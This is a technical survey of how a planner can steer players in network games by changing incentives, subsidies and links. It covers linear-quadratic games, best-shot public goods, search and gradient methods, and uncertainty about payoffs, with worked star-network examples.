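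As the budget grows, the starting incentives matter less and almost all the change follows a single component. How large the budget must be for this to happen depends on the network. In the earlier example, where one link joins two five-person offices, the top component raises everyone's incentives, and the second raises one office's while lowering the other's. Their eigenvalues, 4.24 and 3.83, are close because the offices share only one link. Galeotti and colleagues give a budget above which following the top component alone is guaranteed to be nearly optimal. For the two offices with β = 0.2, this budget is about 1,400 times as large as for one fully linked office of ten with the same starting incentives and top multiplier.

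Some of this advice depends on the form of the costs and payoffs. If the cost of a change were equal to its size, the 2017 version shows that the planner should target only one player. For the pair with complements, the planner could then use a budget of 2 to raise one incentive by 2, giving a welfare of 64.4, compared with 64 from raising both by 1. Large budgets can also lead to recommendations that are impossible to follow. For the pair with substitutes, the best plan requires negative effort once the budget exceeds about 2.8.

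Public goods need separate treatment because a neighbour's effort helps a player but reduces her own reason to contribute. In the version Galeotti and colleagues study, each player contributes to bring a good, such as cleared snow, closer to an ideal level. Welfare is minus the sum of squared efforts, so the planner wants to reduce the effort players need to make. With a small budget, the planner still favours the bottom component, but with a large enough budget, she supplies the good herself and nobody contributes.

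### Very large networks with random shocks

*Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (Neuman and Tuschmann, 2025) extends this approach to incentives that change randomly over time. In the linear-quadratic case, the planner's best intervention in each component is a fixed multiple of players' existing incentives in that component, so it rises in proportion when a shock raises them.

To handle very large networks, Neuman and Tuschmann replace the matrix of links with a graphon, a function that gives the strength of interaction between any two players, each represented by a point from 0 to 1. The planner solves the problem for this continuous population and then applies the solution to the real one, giving player *i* of *N* the intervention computed for the point *i*/*N*. This can be much easier than solving the original problem, for example when the graphon has only a few non-zero eigenvalues.

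If the network is drawn at random from the graphon and the starting incentives match their continuous version closely enough, the loss from using this shortcut shrinks at least as fast as roughly (log *N*/*N*)^(1/4). This bound falls slowly, by a factor of less than three as the number of players grows from 100 to 10,000. The guarantee also requires the number of links per player to grow faster than log *N*, so it does not cover large networks where everyone has only a handful of neighbours.

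### Copying the effect of a link

A planner may also be able to change the links. In games with two actions, changing a link can create a new equilibrium, but here it shifts the only one. Sun, Zhao and Zhou prove in *Structural Interventions in Networks* (2021) that any change in links has the same effect on efforts as some change in the incentives of the players whose links change.

Let *D* be the matrix of changes in links, and let *a*′ be the new equilibrium efforts. Then

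*a*′ = *b* + β(*G* + *D*)*a*′ = (*b* + β*Da*′) + β*Ga*′.

The right-hand side is the equilibrium condition for the old network with incentives *b* + β*Da*′. A new link between two players therefore has the same effect as raising each one's incentive by β times the other's new effort. The planner can calculate the new efforts of the players whose links change without solving the whole new game. They equal (*I* − β*MD*)^(−1) times those players' old efforts, where *M* is (*I* − β*G*)^(−1) and both *M* and *D* keep only the rows and columns for those players.

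Suppose the planner links two leaves of the star with β = 0.2. Each of these leaves now exerts 1.92, so the link has the same effect as raising each one's standalone incentive by 0.2 × 1.92, or about 0.38. When all standalone incentives are 1, raising one player's incentive by one unit raises total effort by that player's effort before the link, which is 1.5 for a leaf. The link therefore raises total effort by about 2 × 0.38 × 1.5, from 10 to 11.15.

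Sun and colleagues use the equivalence to compare link edits. With complements and equal standalone incentives, moving a link from one pair of players to another always raises total effort if the product of the two players' efforts before the move is larger for the new pair. In a criminal network, a planner may instead want to find the player whose removal reduces activity most. With equal incentives again, the reduction is the square of the player's effort divided by her diagonal entry in *M*. For the hub of the star, this is 2.5²/1.25 = 5. Without her, the five leaves exert 1 each, so total effort falls from 10 to 5. Removing several players is harder to plan because the effects of removing two closely connected players overlap, so picking the highest individual scores one at a time can miss the best group.

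Two interventions with the same effect can have different costs, which Sun and colleagues do not model. Under the quadratic cost used by Galeotti and colleagues, using incentives to copy the effect of the link between the two leaves would cost about 0.30. But a planner who only wants the same rise in total effort can get it for about 0.08 by raising all six players' incentives in proportion to their original efforts. For this purpose, the link is worth buying only if it costs less than that.

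### One budget for both

In *Welfare and Distributional Effects of Joint Intervention in Networks* (Kor, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a planner spends one budget on changing both players' incentives and the links between them. Her spending is the sum of the squared changes in incentives plus κ times the sum of the squared changes in link strengths, where κ sets the relative price of changing links. Link strengths are capped low enough that every network she could build has a single equilibrium.

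If the standalone incentives start at zero and no link reaches its limits, the best change in a link is proportional to the product of its two players' numbers in the leading component. With complements, these numbers all have the same sign, so the planner strengthens every link and strengthens those between central players the most. With substitutes, the numbers divide the players into two sides, and the planner strengthens links between the sides and weakens links within each.

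With a large enough budget, the best network is the same whatever the starting point. If efforts are complements, every pair of players has a link at full strength. If they are substitutes, the players form two groups as equal in size as possible, with every link between the groups at full strength and none within them. Because link strength is capped, the total cost of rebuilding the network is limited, whereas the planner can spend any amount on incentives. A planner with a large budget can therefore afford the network that most increases the effect of her spending on incentives.

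The choice of network can make a large difference. Suppose six players have β = 0.2 and link strengths cannot exceed 0.5. With every link at the cap, each unit of a large incentive budget adds about 1.7 to the sum of squared efforts on a star and 4 on the complete network. When efforts are substitutes, the shape of the best network is equally simple, but deciding which players belong in which group is NP-hard.

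The option to change links cannot lower the highest welfare the planner can achieve, since she can leave the links alone. But Kor and colleagues show that this option can make payoffs more unequal when the budget is moderate. With complements, the inequality disappears as the budget becomes very large, because the network becomes complete and everyone has the same position in it.

In an earlier version, Kor and Zhou (2022) suggest treating network design as a long-run intervention, since it can require investments that are hard to reverse. This gives links an advantage over temporary incentives, but only if the players keep the links they are given. Criminals, for example, may replace associates who go to prison. In *Targeting in Adaptive Networks*, Hiller (2020) finds that which players a planner should remove may depend on whether the network adapts afterward.

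### When players choose their own links

Dasaratha and Shah (2026), in *Network Interventions*, study a game with complements in which players choose both their efforts and their links. Player *i* invests *g*ᵢⱼ in her link with player *j*, and the strength of the link is the sum of their investments, *G*ᵢⱼ = *g*ᵢⱼ + *g*ⱼᵢ. Her payoff is

*b*ᵢ*a*ᵢ + β Σ *G*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ − ½*a*ᵢ² + Σ *s*ᵢⱼ*G*ᵢⱼ − ½ Σ *f*ᵢⱼ*g*ᵢⱼ².

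The new terms are the link's intrinsic value *s*ᵢⱼ, which does not depend on anyone's effort, and the cost of investing in the link, which rises with *f*ᵢⱼ. Both *s* and *f* are the same for the two players in a pair. For example, *s* is positive for two students who enjoy each other's company. It is negative for two who would rather avoid each other, and they link only if studying together is useful enough.

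The planner pays player *i* a subsidy of *p*ᵢ per unit of effort and *q*ᵢⱼ per unit of strength in *i*'s link with *j*. The planner wants to maximise a measure that rises with every player's effort, such as total hours of study. The budget covers the money the planner pays out, so the comparison between subsidising effort and subsidising links does not depend on an assumed relative price like κ.

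If player *i* invests in the link at all, she chooses

*g*ᵢⱼ = (β*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ + *s*ᵢⱼ + *q*ᵢⱼ)/*f*ᵢⱼ.

Raising her link subsidy by a small amount therefore makes her invest 1/*f*ᵢⱼ times that amount more, before anyone's effort changes. The stronger link raises her return on effort in proportion to *a*ⱼ and player *j*'s in proportion to *a*ᵢ. Effort subsidies could have done the same, and every later response is identical. If *W* is the planner's objective, the gains are related by

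d*W*/d*q*ᵢⱼ = (β/*f*ᵢⱼ)(*a*ⱼ d*W*/d*p*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ d*W*/d*p*ⱼ).

The planner can thus get the same gain from a link subsidy or from two effort subsidies, and should use whichever is cheaper. Dasaratha and Shah show that the link subsidy costs more by

2(*s*ᵢⱼ + *q*ᵢⱼ + *q*ⱼᵢ)/*f*ᵢⱼ

for each unit by which it rises. For example, suppose two players each exert an effort of 2, with β = ½, *f* = 10 and no subsidies so far. The planner can raise one player's link subsidy by 0.01, or get the same effect by raising both effort subsidies by 0.001. The table compares the costs, with standalone incentives adjusted so that both efforts are 2 in every row.

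| Intrinsic value of the link | Link strength | Cost of the link subsidy | Cost of the two effort subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

In the first row, the players' efforts account for 0.4 of the link's strength, and the other 0.2 would form without any effort. A link subsidy pays for the full 0.6, including the 0.2 that exists because the players like each other. When the intrinsic value is zero, the two kinds of subsidy cost the same at first, but once the planner subsidises the link, any further increase costs more than the effort subsidies because of the cost formula.

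The best policy therefore never subsidises a link whose intrinsic value is zero or positive. This holds even if links are easy to form and players invest too little in them because each benefits from the other's investment. Rewarding effort makes players want stronger links, so they invest in them without a link subsidy.

When the intrinsic value is negative, the existing link is weaker than the players' efforts alone would make it, so a subsidy on it costs less. If both players invest in the link and the best policy subsidises both their efforts, it must also subsidise the link. The two players' link subsidies then add up to −*s*ᵢⱼ, by the first-order conditions in the proof. With *s* = −1, for example, the planner could pay each player ½ per unit of link strength, offsetting half of each one's dislike. If the best policy subsidises only one player's effort, or neither, the result does not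 determine whether to subsidise the link.

Even a planner who cares only about the total strength of links may do better by subsidising effort too. In Dasaratha and Shah's simulations with positive intrinsic values, subsidising links alone could be far from the best policy for such a planner.

The results depend on two assumptions about the best policy. One is that the equilibrium players select changes smoothly when the planner adjusts the subsidies slightly. This is restrictive because a game with chosen links can have several equilibria. Suppose two players have *b* = 0.3, β = 1, *f* = 2 and *s* = 0. If both exert the same effort *a*, the link has strength *a*², so equilibrium requires *a* = 0.3 + *a*³, which has two positive solutions, about 0.34 and 0.79. The theorem compares small changes around whichever equilibrium the players select, and does not show how a planner could move them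 from one equilibrium to the other.

The other assumption is that the budget binds, so the planner could achieve more with more money. This can fail at an unstable equilibrium, such as the one at 0.79. There, increasing *b* from 0.3 to 0.31 lowers equilibrium effort to 0.77, so a subsidy would appear to discourage effort. At the stable equilibrium, the same change raises effort.

The advice not to subsidise links with non-negative intrinsic value also holds when the cost of forming links rises more steeply than a quadratic and the benefit that effort creates through links rises less than proportionally. The cost of effort can take any convex form. For links with negative intrinsic value, the conditions are instead that the cost of links does not rise too steeply and that the benefits of effort rise at least proportionally.

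### When players form links for other reasons

Students may choose friends without thinking about how those friends will affect their studying. Dasaratha and Shah therefore also consider players who form links first, based only on each link's intrinsic value, subsidy and cost. Each player invests *g*ᵢⱼ = (*s*ᵢⱼ + *q*ᵢⱼ)/*f*ᵢⱼ, then chooses effort on the resulting network. If the unsubsidised network is well enough connected and β times its largest eigenvalue is close enough to 1, the best policy subsidises only links.

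For example, suppose two players have standalone incentives of 1, with β = 1 and *f* = 20. The first money spent on equal effort subsidies raises total effort by 1 per unit spent, whatever the strength of the players' link. For equal link subsidies, the rate is 0.68 if the link has strength ⅓, when each player exerts an effort of 1.5, and 11 if the link has strength 0.9, when each exerts 10.

Effort subsidies are expensive in the second case because the planner pays for every unit of an already high effort. With a link subsidy, the planner pays only for the link's strength, and the extra strength multiplies the partner's high effort. This advantage disappears when players choose links with the game in mind, because high efforts then lead to strong links, which are expensive to subsidise. Effort subsidies also strengthen links without further payment.

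A planner therefore needs to know why people form links and how much those links matter. If classmates who get along choose how much to study together because it helps their work, she should reward studying. If they make friends for purely social reasons and their friendships strongly affect how much they study, she may do better to encourage the friendships. The Air Force Academy experiment on peer groups, discussed later, also bears on whether students form the ties a planner intends.

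The case for subsidising only links applies to a narrow range of budgets. In the example with a link of strength 0.9, a budget of 2 is enough to raise the strength to 1, and equilibrium efforts grow without limit as the strength approaches 1. The theorem therefore requires the budget to shrink towards zero as the network approaches that point.

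## Searching over interventions with best-response dynamics as the model

A planner who tests one change at a time and keeps only those that help can miss changes that help only in combination. On the two joined stars, suppose one hub and the other hub's five leaves invest. Removing the link between the hubs changes nobody's action. Paying the idle hub to invest, with the link still in place, makes the other hub stop and that hub's leaves start, which is the mirror image of the original outcome and no better. Making both changes raises welfare from 9 to 11.

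Darvariu and colleagues proposed a "deterministic MDP" (a Markov decision process where each move has only one possible result) for the search they suggested in 2021. They did not define the MDP's states, moves or rewards.

### A decision process for the planner

No published paper seems to define the full process. One way to do so is:

- **State:** the network, the payments on offer and the players' current actions.
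- **Moves:** offer a player a payment for one of her actions, withdraw a payment, add a link, remove a link, or wait.
- **Transition:** payments and links change at once, but players respond only when the planner waits. They then revise one at a time, by best response, until nobody wants to switch.
- **Reward:** each wait costs the payments due and each link edit costs its price. At the end, the planner receives β times a score for how close the players are to the target, where β sets how much she is willing to spend to get closer.

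Because players respond only to a wait, the planner can make several changes before anyone reacts.

In the best-shot game, only two payments per player matter. Paying a player slightly more than her cost *c* to invest makes her invest whatever her neighbours do, and paying her slightly more than 1 − *c* not to invest ensures that she doesn't. Smaller payments change nothing. On the six-player star, the planner has 28 moves: 12 payments to switch on or off, 15 possible links to add or remove, and waiting. There are about 615,000 sequences of four moves, so a computer can try them all. With 20 players, there are 231 moves and about 2.8 billion such sequences.

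For payments alone, *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward of the same form: β times a score for the players' final behaviour, minus the planner's total payments. Its framework allows any players whose next strategies depend, deterministically or randomly, only on their current strategies and payoffs. This includes best-response dynamics with random activation, so the payments half of the 2021 proposal is a special case of this framework.

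Huang and colleagues also prove that a successful steering strategy exists if the planner has enough time and can make large enough payments. The theorem assumes that players adjust gradually and always give every action some probability, so it does not cover best-response dynamics.

### Comparing plans on the star

Suppose only the leaves of the star invest, at a cost of 0.5 each, and the planner wants only the hub to invest. The table shows what happens after she withdraws all payments and restores the original links.

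| Plan | Changes needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the hub to invest | 1 payment of just over 0.5 | 100% |
| Pay four leaves to stop | 4 payments of just over 0.5 | 0% |
| Pay all five leaves to stop | 5 payments of just over 0.5 | 100% |
| Remove all links, wait, then restore them together | 10 link edits | 1 in 6 |
| Remove all links, wait, then restore them one at a time, waiting after each | 10 link edits | 1 in 32 |

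Paying the hub works in any activation order, because the hub invests at its next turn and the leaves then stop. Paying only four leaves to stop fails because the hub can still rely on the fifth, and the four start investing again when the payments end. Paying all five leaves to stop means the hub has to invest for itself, and the leaves then have no reason to restart, but this costs five times as much per round as paying the hub.

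Removing all the links leaves every player without neighbours, so the hub starts investing and the leaves continue. When the planner restores all the links at once, all six players are investing and each would rather stop. If the hub revises while any leaf still invests, the hub stops, and the leaves end up investing as before. The plan therefore works only if all five leaves revise before the hub does.

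If every player is equally likely to have the next turn, the first to revise is a leaf with probability 5/6. Among the five players who have not yet revised, the next is a leaf with probability 4/5, and so on. The chance that the hub is last is

5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

Restoring the links one at a time is worse. Each new link joins the hub to a leaf who is also investing, and whichever of the two revises first stops investing. The hub keeps investing only if the leaf revises first all five times, which has probability (1/2)⁵, or 1/32.

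If an attempt to restore the links together fails, the star returns to its starting state and the planner can try again. She needs six attempts on average, or 60 link edits.

A less obvious plan needs only 24 edits on average:

1. The planner links all the leaves to one another, which takes ten edits. Everyone is now linked to everyone else, so exactly one leaf keeps investing.
2. She removes the link between that leaf and the hub. The hub no longer has an investing neighbour, so it starts to invest.
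3. She restores the link. If the leaf revises first, it stops and only the hub invests. If the hub revises first, it stops, but the leaf still serves everyone, so the planner can repeat steps 2 and 3.
4. Once only the hub invests, she removes the ten extra links. Every leaf still has the hub, so nobody switches.

On average, the planner needs two tries at steps 2 and 3, and each try takes two edits. This plan costs far more than one payment unless links are nearly free, but it would work even if the planner had no money to give the players.

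### Which activation order to plan for

As the star shows, the process is not always deterministic. If the order is uncertain, the planner can judge a plan by its best, average or worst result. Suppose each link edit costs *q* and reaching the target is worth *V*. Removing and restoring all the links once costs 10*q*. A planner who assumes the best order will try this if *V* is above 10*q*, one who goes by the average result will try it if *V* is above 60*q*, and one who assumes the worst order will never try it.

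Planning for the best case makes sense if the planner can choose the order. An employer who asks staff one by one whether they will bring a car next month can ask the leaves first, and the 1-in-6 plan then always works.

The average is easy to estimate by simulation, since about 210 runs are enough to estimate a success rate of 1/6 to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Simulation is much less useful for the worst case. The first turns of six players can come in 720 different orders, and a plan that fails in only one of them has a 75% chance of passing 210 random tests. With 20 players, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

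Huang and colleagues face a similar choice, because their planner is unsure which of several models describes the players. They maximise the average reward over the models and prove that if β is large enough, the result is also good in the worst case. This works because a shortfall from the target cannot be negative, so if the average shortfall over *m* models is at most ε/*m*, no single model can have a shortfall above ε. But applying this to activation orders would require an extremely small average failure rate, because *m* would be the number of possible orders, which is very large.

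In the best-shot game, the planner can often use a structural check instead. The order of moves can affect the final result only if play passes through a state where two linked, unpaid players both invest or both lack an investing neighbour, because only then can one player's switch permanently remove the other's reason to switch. Paying the hub of the star never creates such a state, but restoring the links does.

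### How to score the result

The planner could measure distance from the target by counting the players whose actions differ from it, or by comparing welfare. An intervention can reduce one distance while increasing the other. The table shows what happens on the star as the planner pays more leaves to stop. Welfare here excludes the payments.

| Leaves paid to stop | Players not at their target action | Social welfare | Players not at their target action after payments end |
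|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |

Each payment increases the number of actions that match the target, but each of the first four lowers welfare. A search guided by welfare would therefore stop before the fifth payment, while one guided by the number of matching actions might return a plan to pay four leaves, which has no lasting effect.

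To avoid rewarding such plans, the process can require the planner to withdraw all payments and wait again before it scores the outcome. This rule would exclude arrangements that need permanent support, such as paying both hubs on the joined stars while the link between them remains. Those payments cost slightly more than 1 a round and raise welfare by 2, so a planner may think them worthwhile. If the process allows lasting payments, it should charge her for every future round in which she expects to pay.

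Darvariu and colleagues wanted interventions that bring players "arbitrarily close to the goal state". This is not always possible when actions are binary. The star has only two equilibria without payments, and each of the six players acts differently in one than in the other, so any lasting outcome matches the goal for all of them or for none.

The choice of measure also matters when the planner can leave new links in place. If she links all the leaves of the star to one another, a single leaf ends up investing. Welfare is 5.5, the same as in the target, but two players are not at their target actions. This outcome satisfies a planner who only cares about welfare, but not one who chose the hub because its fire station is easier to maintain.

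### How hard the search is

Several known NP-hard problems are special cases of this process. For example, if payments are free, links are fixed and the score is final welfare, the planner has to find the best equilibrium, which is NP-hard in the best-shot game.

Suppose payments are free but link edits are not. The planner can use payments to move everyone to any outcome and then stop paying. The outcome lasts exactly when it is an equilibrium of the edited network, so she faces the link-editing problem that Kempe and colleagues studied in 2020. The easy and hard cases of that problem both carry over. If the planner knows exactly who should invest and benefits are concave, convex or sigmoid, the matching method finds the cheapest edits without a general search.

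In coordination games, choosing whom to pay can be the hard part. Suppose everyone starts on B in the majority game with fixed links, and the planner wants to bring everyone to A by paying as few different players as possible. Any group whose payments achieve this must be a control set, even if the planner pays its members at different times, because keeping all of them on A throughout could only help. The result of Como and colleagues therefore implies that finding the smallest such group is NP-hard.

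None of these results shows how hard it is to find the cheapest payments for a fixed target in the best-shot game. Finding payments that work is easy, since the planner can pay every target investor who is not yet investing.

Simulating one wait in the best-shot game takes little computation. Paid players need at most one round to switch, and the others then settle within two more, by the result of Hirvonen and colleagues. A simulation with 100 players therefore needs at most 300 best-response calculations. Play may never settle in populations that mix conformists and rebels, so the simulation needs a limit on the number of turns.

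One simulation is enough when the activation order does not affect the result. This is true in a two-action coordination game if players start at an equilibrium and the planner only adds rewards for A. It is also true in a public goods game with convex benefits if the planner only adds links and rewards for investing, because neither change gives anyone a reason to stop investing. The same holds if the planner only removes links and rewards, because removing them gives no one a reason to start investing. If the planner both adds and removes them before waiting for players to respond, the order may matter.

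### Choosing a search method

Tree search suits a planner who has one network and can simulate the players. It can find pairs of moves that work only together, such as the payment and link removal on the joined stars. But it may need many more simulations than in the 2021 experiments, because a random series of payments and link edits will often leave the players where they started. In those experiments, every completed run produced an equilibrium with a useful score.

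*Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) describes a tree search that the three had developed for adding links to metro and internet networks. It considers only promising moves, takes costs into account when completing a plan at random, and stores the best sequence found. Storing the best sequence is risky when activation is random. The plan that removes and restores the star's links fails five times in six, but a lucky run reaches the target exactly, so the search could store the plan as perfect. The planner should instead store average results and let the tree branch after each wait.

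Greedy rules that compare progress with cost, such as IPRO and INRO, are faster and suit coordination games. A greedy rule would also solve the star, because paying the hub about 0.5 corrects six actions, while paying a leaf the same amount corrects one. But on the joined stars it would find no useful first move.

Simulated annealing could improve a complete plan by changing one move, simulating the result and sometimes accepting a worse plan. This would let it revise early choices that a greedy rule would keep. Testing every plan on the same activation orders would make it less likely that one plan scores better than another by luck.

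If a planner faces many similar networks, it may be worth training a program to choose interventions. Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2020), in *Goal-directed graph construction using reinforcement learning*, trained one to add links. To keep the number of options small, the program chooses one end of a link and then the other. On a 20-node network, it makes two choices from at most 20 nodes instead of one from up to 190 links. The program learns by trial and error and receives a reward only after adding its last link.

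The goal was robustness, measured by the share of nodes that someone must remove before the network splits. This share depends on the order of removal, so the researchers averaged it over many simulated orders, much as a planner could average over activation orders. One test removed nodes in random order. Another represented a deliberate attack by removing the best-connected nodes first.

The trained program did not always beat simpler methods. When it added ten links to 20-node networks with hubs, it raised the share by 0.211 under random removal and 0.272 under attack, compared with 0.180 and 0.246 for the best simpler method. On Erdős–Rényi networks under attack, a greedy rule raised the share by 0.477 and the program by 0.461. The researchers also trained the program separately on 14 real road and power networks, ten times on each. Its average result beat every simpler method on 12 of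 the 14 networks under attack, but on only 4 under random removal.

After training on 20-node networks, the program also did well on networks of up to 100 nodes when removal was random. Under attack, it fell behind simpler methods as the networks grew. A planner should therefore be cautious about training on small games and applying the result to large ones. Steering also requires a wider set of moves, because the planner may have to remove links or undo earlier changes.

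In their 2024 survey, Darvariu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does best on problems that lack a good specialised algorithm. On heavily studied problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, it still performs worse than established solvers. Many steering problems already have a specialised method for at least one part, so a sensible approach is to use integer programming to choose the target, matching to find link edits where matching applies, and a general search only for what remains.

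### Why gradients get stuck

When effort is continuous, the planner can calculate how a small change in an incentive would affect the equilibrium, then adjust the incentive in the direction that helps. Earlier methods let the players reach equilibrium after every change in incentives. *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a fast alternative. The players and the planner each take one small step at a time, and the planner estimates the effect on the eventual equilibrium from the players' current behaviour.

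If *v*(*x*, θ) lists how much each player would gain from slightly more effort, given efforts *x* and incentives θ, equilibrium requires *v* = 0. Differentiating this condition gives the effect of incentives on equilibrium efforts:

d*x*/dθ = −(∂*v*/∂*x*)^(−1) (∂*v*/∂θ).

In the linear-quadratic game, *v* = *b* + θ + β*Gx* − *x*, where β is now the strength of players' influence on one another. The formula then gives (*I* − β*G*)^(−1), the matrix that earlier turned standalone incentives into efforts.

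Liu and colleagues tested their method on a model of 100 polluting firms, each with its own emission tax. The method found the best taxes in 2.1 seconds, compared with 11.3 and 71.6 seconds for two methods that solved for the equilibrium at every step. Their convergence proof assumes that the game has a single, strongly stable equilibrium for every set of incentives.

Binary actions make the search harder regardless of how many equilibria there are. On the star, starting with only the leaves investing, final welfare is 3.5 for any payment to the hub below 0.5 and 5.5 for any payment above it. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so a planner who starts with no payment can't tell from the slope that a larger one would help. Link edits have the same problem, because a link is either present or absent.

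Liu and colleagues suggest that when the equilibria form a connected region, the planner can smooth the problem by assuming that players make occasional mistakes. Suppose that while all the leaves invest, the hub invests with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(*p* − 0.5)/η)),

where *p* is the payment and η measures how error-prone the hub is. If η is 0.5, the first 0.01 of payment raises the probability by about 0.4 percentage points, which is enough to guide a search. But the hub would then invest 27% of the time without any payment, which is a poor model of a player who best responds. If η is 0.05, the model is more realistic, but the same payment raises the probability by only about 0.001 percentage points.

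In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) use correlated equilibria because a game's Nash equilibria can form separate groups, which appear or disappear as incentives change. In a correlated equilibrium, players receive recommendations, possibly chosen at random, and no player gains by ignoring their own. Correlated equilibria form a single convex set. From the approximate correlated equilibria, they select the most random one, which changes continuously with the payoffs. A neural network predicts this equilibrium, and they use its gradients to train a second network that designs the incentives.

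The selected equilibrium depends only on the current payoffs, so the prediction for the star is the same whether the hub or the leaves are now investing. The method cannot represent a temporary payment with a lasting effect, because removing the payment restores the original prediction. It also needs every player's payoff for every combination of actions, or about 21 million numbers for 20 players with two actions each. Thoma and colleagues trained their design network on games of up to 16 by 16 actions.

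Dasaratha and Shah's comparison of effort and link subsidies relies on similar smoothness. A planner can therefore use gradients to set subsidy sizes when effort is continuous, but needs a discrete search in the best-shot game.

### What researchers have built since 2021

No published paper seems to have combined payments and link edits in a search based on best-response dynamics. The 2024 survey by Darvariu and colleagues treats changing a network and controlling a process on a fixed network as separate problems and places their own work on the best-shot game under the second. Others have since built parts of the proposal.

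The closest work on payments is by Huang and colleagues. In one experiment, two players each choose whether to hunt a stag or gather. Each gets 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt and one where both gather. The players gradually adjust their probabilities of choosing each action, and from many starting points they end up gathering. A payment strategy trained by reinforcement learning led them to hunt instead.

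Players who best respond would be easier to steer than gradual learners. If both gather, the planner can pay one of them slightly more than 2 to hunt, and the other then prefers to hunt too. Once both hunt, the payment can end. Gradual learners need support until each hunts more than two-thirds of the time, at which point hunting is the better choice for both.

In *Adaptive Network Intervention for Complex Systems*, Chen and Heydari (2024) trained a manager to add or remove one link at a time on networks of 10 and 20 players. Like the 2020 program, the manager picks one end of the link and then the other. It outperformed both random edits and a program that chose directly among all the links.

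The players in this experiment imitate their neighbours instead of best responding. Each is a cooperator or a defector in a prisoner's dilemma, and may copy a neighbour who earned more. Defecting always gives a higher payoff, so best-responding players would all defect whatever links the manager chose. With imitation, the manager could protect cooperation by separating cooperators from defectors. In one 20-player example with a 50% chance of imitation per step, 10 of the 13 original cooperators were still cooperating at the end. When players always considered copying a neighbour, every cooperator had become a defector by the middle of the game.

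Some of the manager's success may have come from removing links rather than from steering the players. All the payoffs are zero or negative, and every link lowers the combined payoff of its two players, so removing links raises welfare even if nobody changes behaviour. The manager could not disconnect the network, but when imitation was strongest, the final networks had about two links per player, close to the minimum of 1.9 needed to keep 20 players connected. A comparison with a simple rule that removed the most harmful links would have shown how much the training added.

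*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) is more distantly related. Its planner observes shared resources across a network and learns how to divide each local pool among the players. The planner's reward is the average resource level at the next step, and it has no target equilibrium.

### A general framework from 2026

*Breaking Status-Quo Inertia in Living Temporal Games* (Eshaghi Gordji, Jabbari and colleagues, 2026) defines interventions that can combine payments, link changes and public signals, though none of its theorems concerns what public signals can achieve. Players move between states such as active and asleep in continuous time, and each switch reduces their payoff.

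In this framework, an intervention implements a target if the target is an equilibrium of the new game and the status quo is not. Players may still not reach the target. In the earlier triangle, A invests and the planner wants B to take over. Paying A to stop satisfies the definition, because A investing is no longer an equilibrium and B investing is. But C may take over instead. The decision process described above would detect this, because it simulates what players do after the change.

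Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues also try to measure how firmly players are stuck. For each player, they take the largest gain any strategy offers over her status-quo strategy. They reverse its sign and call the smallest result across players the "inertia depth". But these strategies include the status quo itself, whose gain is zero. Since no other strategy does better at an equilibrium, the depth is always zero, and their theorem that small payments cannot dislodge the status quo is vacuous.

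In a game with two actions, leaving out the status-quo action fixes the measure. The star's bad equilibrium then has a depth of 0.5, the amount any player loses by switching alone. A planner who can both pay and fine players can break this equilibrium only if she can use amounts of at least 0.25, for example by paying the hub 0.25 for investing and fining it 0.25 for not investing.

They also state that for any limit *B* on payments, there are games in which payments fail but changing one link succeeds. In the proof sketch, becoming active costs a player *B* + 1. However, *B* limits the payment per unit of time, so a player could collect up to 2*B* over two units, which is more than *B* + 1 if *B* is above 1. The claim can still be proved by making the cost of becoming active larger than the total the planner could pay over the whole game, and the benefit of coordinating larger still.

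The star is a simpler example where changing links works but payments fail. If the planner can pay each player at most 0.4 a round and cannot impose fines, no payment will make the hub invest or a leaf stop investing. The 24-edit plan still reaches the target because it only changes links.

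## When the planner does not know the payoffs or the network

Most of the methods so far require the planner to know the players' payoffs, their links, their current actions and the rule by which they revise those actions. A real planner may be wrong about any of these. For example, suppose only the leaves of the six-player star invest. The planner believes that investing would cost the hub 0.5, so she offers it 0.51 a round to invest.

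| Hub's true cost | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | The hub invests, and the planner pays 0.21 a round more than she needed to |
| 0.5 | The hub invests, as planned |
| 0.6 | The hub refuses, and nothing changes |
| 1.2 | The hub refuses, and a higher offer would work only for as long as it lasted |

In the last case the target is not an equilibrium, because the hub's cost is above 1.

If the hub best responds, the planner can find the hub's cost by raising the offer in steps of 0.1 until the hub accepts. She pays nothing for refused offers and overpays by at most 0.1 a round. But each offer has to stand until the hub's next turn, and she learns nothing about the leaves. If their costs are much lower than the hub's, as in the earlier example with unequal costs, her payments will have lowered welfare.

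### Subsidies that follow behaviour

When effort is continuous, the planner can adjust subsidies as she watches the players. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, analyse a rule that moves each player's subsidy towards her externality, the effect of her effort on everyone else. In terms of payoffs, let *a*ₖ be the players' efforts at step *k*, and *s*ₖ their subsidies per unit of effort. The two change together:

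*a*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − γₖ)*a*ₖ + γₖ *f*(*a*ₖ, *s*ₖ),

*s*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηₖ)*s*ₖ + ηₖ *e*(*a*ₖ).

Here *f* is the rule players use to revise their effort, such as best response. The externality *e* is what one more unit of a player's effort adds to the planner's objective, minus what it adds to that player's own payoff. If *e* is negative, the subsidy becomes a tax.

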